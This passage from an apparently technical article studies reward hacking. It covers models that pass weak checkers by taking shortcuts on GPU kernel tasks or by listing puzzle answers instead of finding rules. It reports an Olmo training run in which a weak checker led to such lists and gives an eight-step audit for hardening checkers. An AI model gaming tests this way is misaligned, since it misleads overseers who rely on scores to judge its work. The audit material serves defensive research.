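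The two changes affect different tasks very differently. Level 1 has single operations such as ReLU, and Level 2 has chains of operations, many of which include a matrix multiplication.

| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| One change | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) |
| Both changes | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On Level 2, nearly all of the drop came from the fairer baseline. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the average by 15%. A few large shortcuts can change the average that much, since replacing a result of 1 with a 374-fold result raises the geometric mean of 100 tasks by about 6%.

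The results are similar when counted by task. The baseline alone substantially changed the result of at least one model on 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone did so on 29, and both did so on six. The hidden tests reject honest numerical mistakes as well as shortcuts, so at most 35 tasks (29 plus six, or 14%) had a shortcut that these tests caught.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

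When a task requires a rule, a checker that only tests the rule on known examples will also accept a list of the correct answers for those examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels.

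Some models listed the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound") instead of giving a rule. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars listed by name. Both kinds of answer pass the checker, even though they copy the labels and ignore the colours, lengths and loads that the puzzle is about.

The researchers exposed these lists by renaming every train and car while keeping the descriptions and labels the same, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list fails because the puzzle no longer contains a "train 0".

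This is an invariance test, which a constant policy always passes. It works here because a list depends on the trains' names, which have no bearing on which way a train goes. A constant rule, such as "every train is eastbound", would pass the renaming test but fail the ordinary check because some trains go west, so both checks are needed.

The tester also has to reuse the model's original answer, because a model that answered again after the renaming could write a new list with the new names. Renaming doesn't catch every kind of memorisation. An answer that described each eastbound train in full detail, without using its name, would still pass, and the tester would need new trains to show that it wasn't a general rule.

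GPT-5-mini used more of these shortcuts when it had more time to reason. The table covers 1,000 puzzles at each level of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Solved with a real rule | Lists accepted by the usual checker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 68% | 32 |
| High | 80% | 84 |

More reasoning effort also produced more real solutions, but the lists were concentrated in the hardest puzzles. (The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 lists at high effort instead of 84.) On the hardest quarter, GPT-5-mini at high effort found a real rule for 44% of the puzzles and wrote an acceptable list for another 24%. The smaller GPT-5-nano found a rule for only 3% of them, but the usual checker would have credited it with solving about 77%.

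The paper attributes the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The models trained without it wrote no lists, but two of the three Olmo models trained with it wrote none either. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the comparison is partly guesswork.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the reward checker. One copy earned reward for passing the usual check, and the other for passing the check on the renamed puzzle. In the first run, scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed close to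 zero. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one run per checker, on one type of puzzle, but the experiment shows that training with a weak checker can lead a model to write lists.

### An audit in eight steps

Most of this audit needs only the tasks, the checker and a reference solution. A developer can finish the first five steps before training.

1. **Find out whether the correct answer varies.** Run the reference solution with several random seeds on several kinds of input. If the output changes only for inputs outside the current tests, add those inputs. If it never changes, look for an algebraic reason, and stop using the task as a measure of skill if there is one.

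2. **Submit answers that don't use the input.** Along with the null models and do-nothing agents described earlier, try zeros, a stored output from another case, an unchanged copy of the input, a list of the given labels, and openers such as "Solution". Record the best score that any of them earns on each task. If it is close to what an honest policy earns at the start of training, the reward gives that policy little reason to use its input.

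3. **Compare the permitted error with the size of the correct answer.** Measure errors relative to that size where possible. For averages over many random numbers, add small cases that the auditor can work out by hand.

4. **Change the inputs so that each cheap answer becomes wrong.** Negative numbers do this for the unchanged copy in the ReLU task. Keep some cases that match the published test in every other respect, because a program may behave properly whenever it meets an unfamiliar size or format.

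5. **Rename whatever shouldn't matter.** If the answer is a rule or a program, run the same answer on the renamed case and then on new cases. This step will not catch a constant answer, so it can't replace the fourth.

6. **Estimate the exposure of each loophole before training.** Sample a few thousand responses from the starting policy, count the patterns that the checker wrongly accepts, and repeat this for hard prompts alone. Repair the loopholes with the highest exposure first, then calculate it again, because closing one may leave another in the lead.

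7. **Check that good answers still pass.** Break the results down by type of question, since a judge that rejects one type can teach a policy to refuse it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found ways to pass 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16%) without solving them, and built a system in which one model attacks a checker, another repairs it and a third tries to solve the task honestly. On KernelBench, they replaced the honest solver with a single reference solution to save time. The repairs then blocked a standard way of loading GPU code that the reference solution didn't happen to use.

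8. **Keep a second checker out of the reward and watch it during training.** A growing gap between the two scores is a warning, as in the Olmo experiment. So are sudden drops in response length and a rising share of identical responses. Read the highest-scoring outputs by hand and compare them with physical limits. For instance, an Nvidia H200 needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read and write the 1.6 billion numbers in the ReLU task, so any program that finishes sooner has skipped some of the work.
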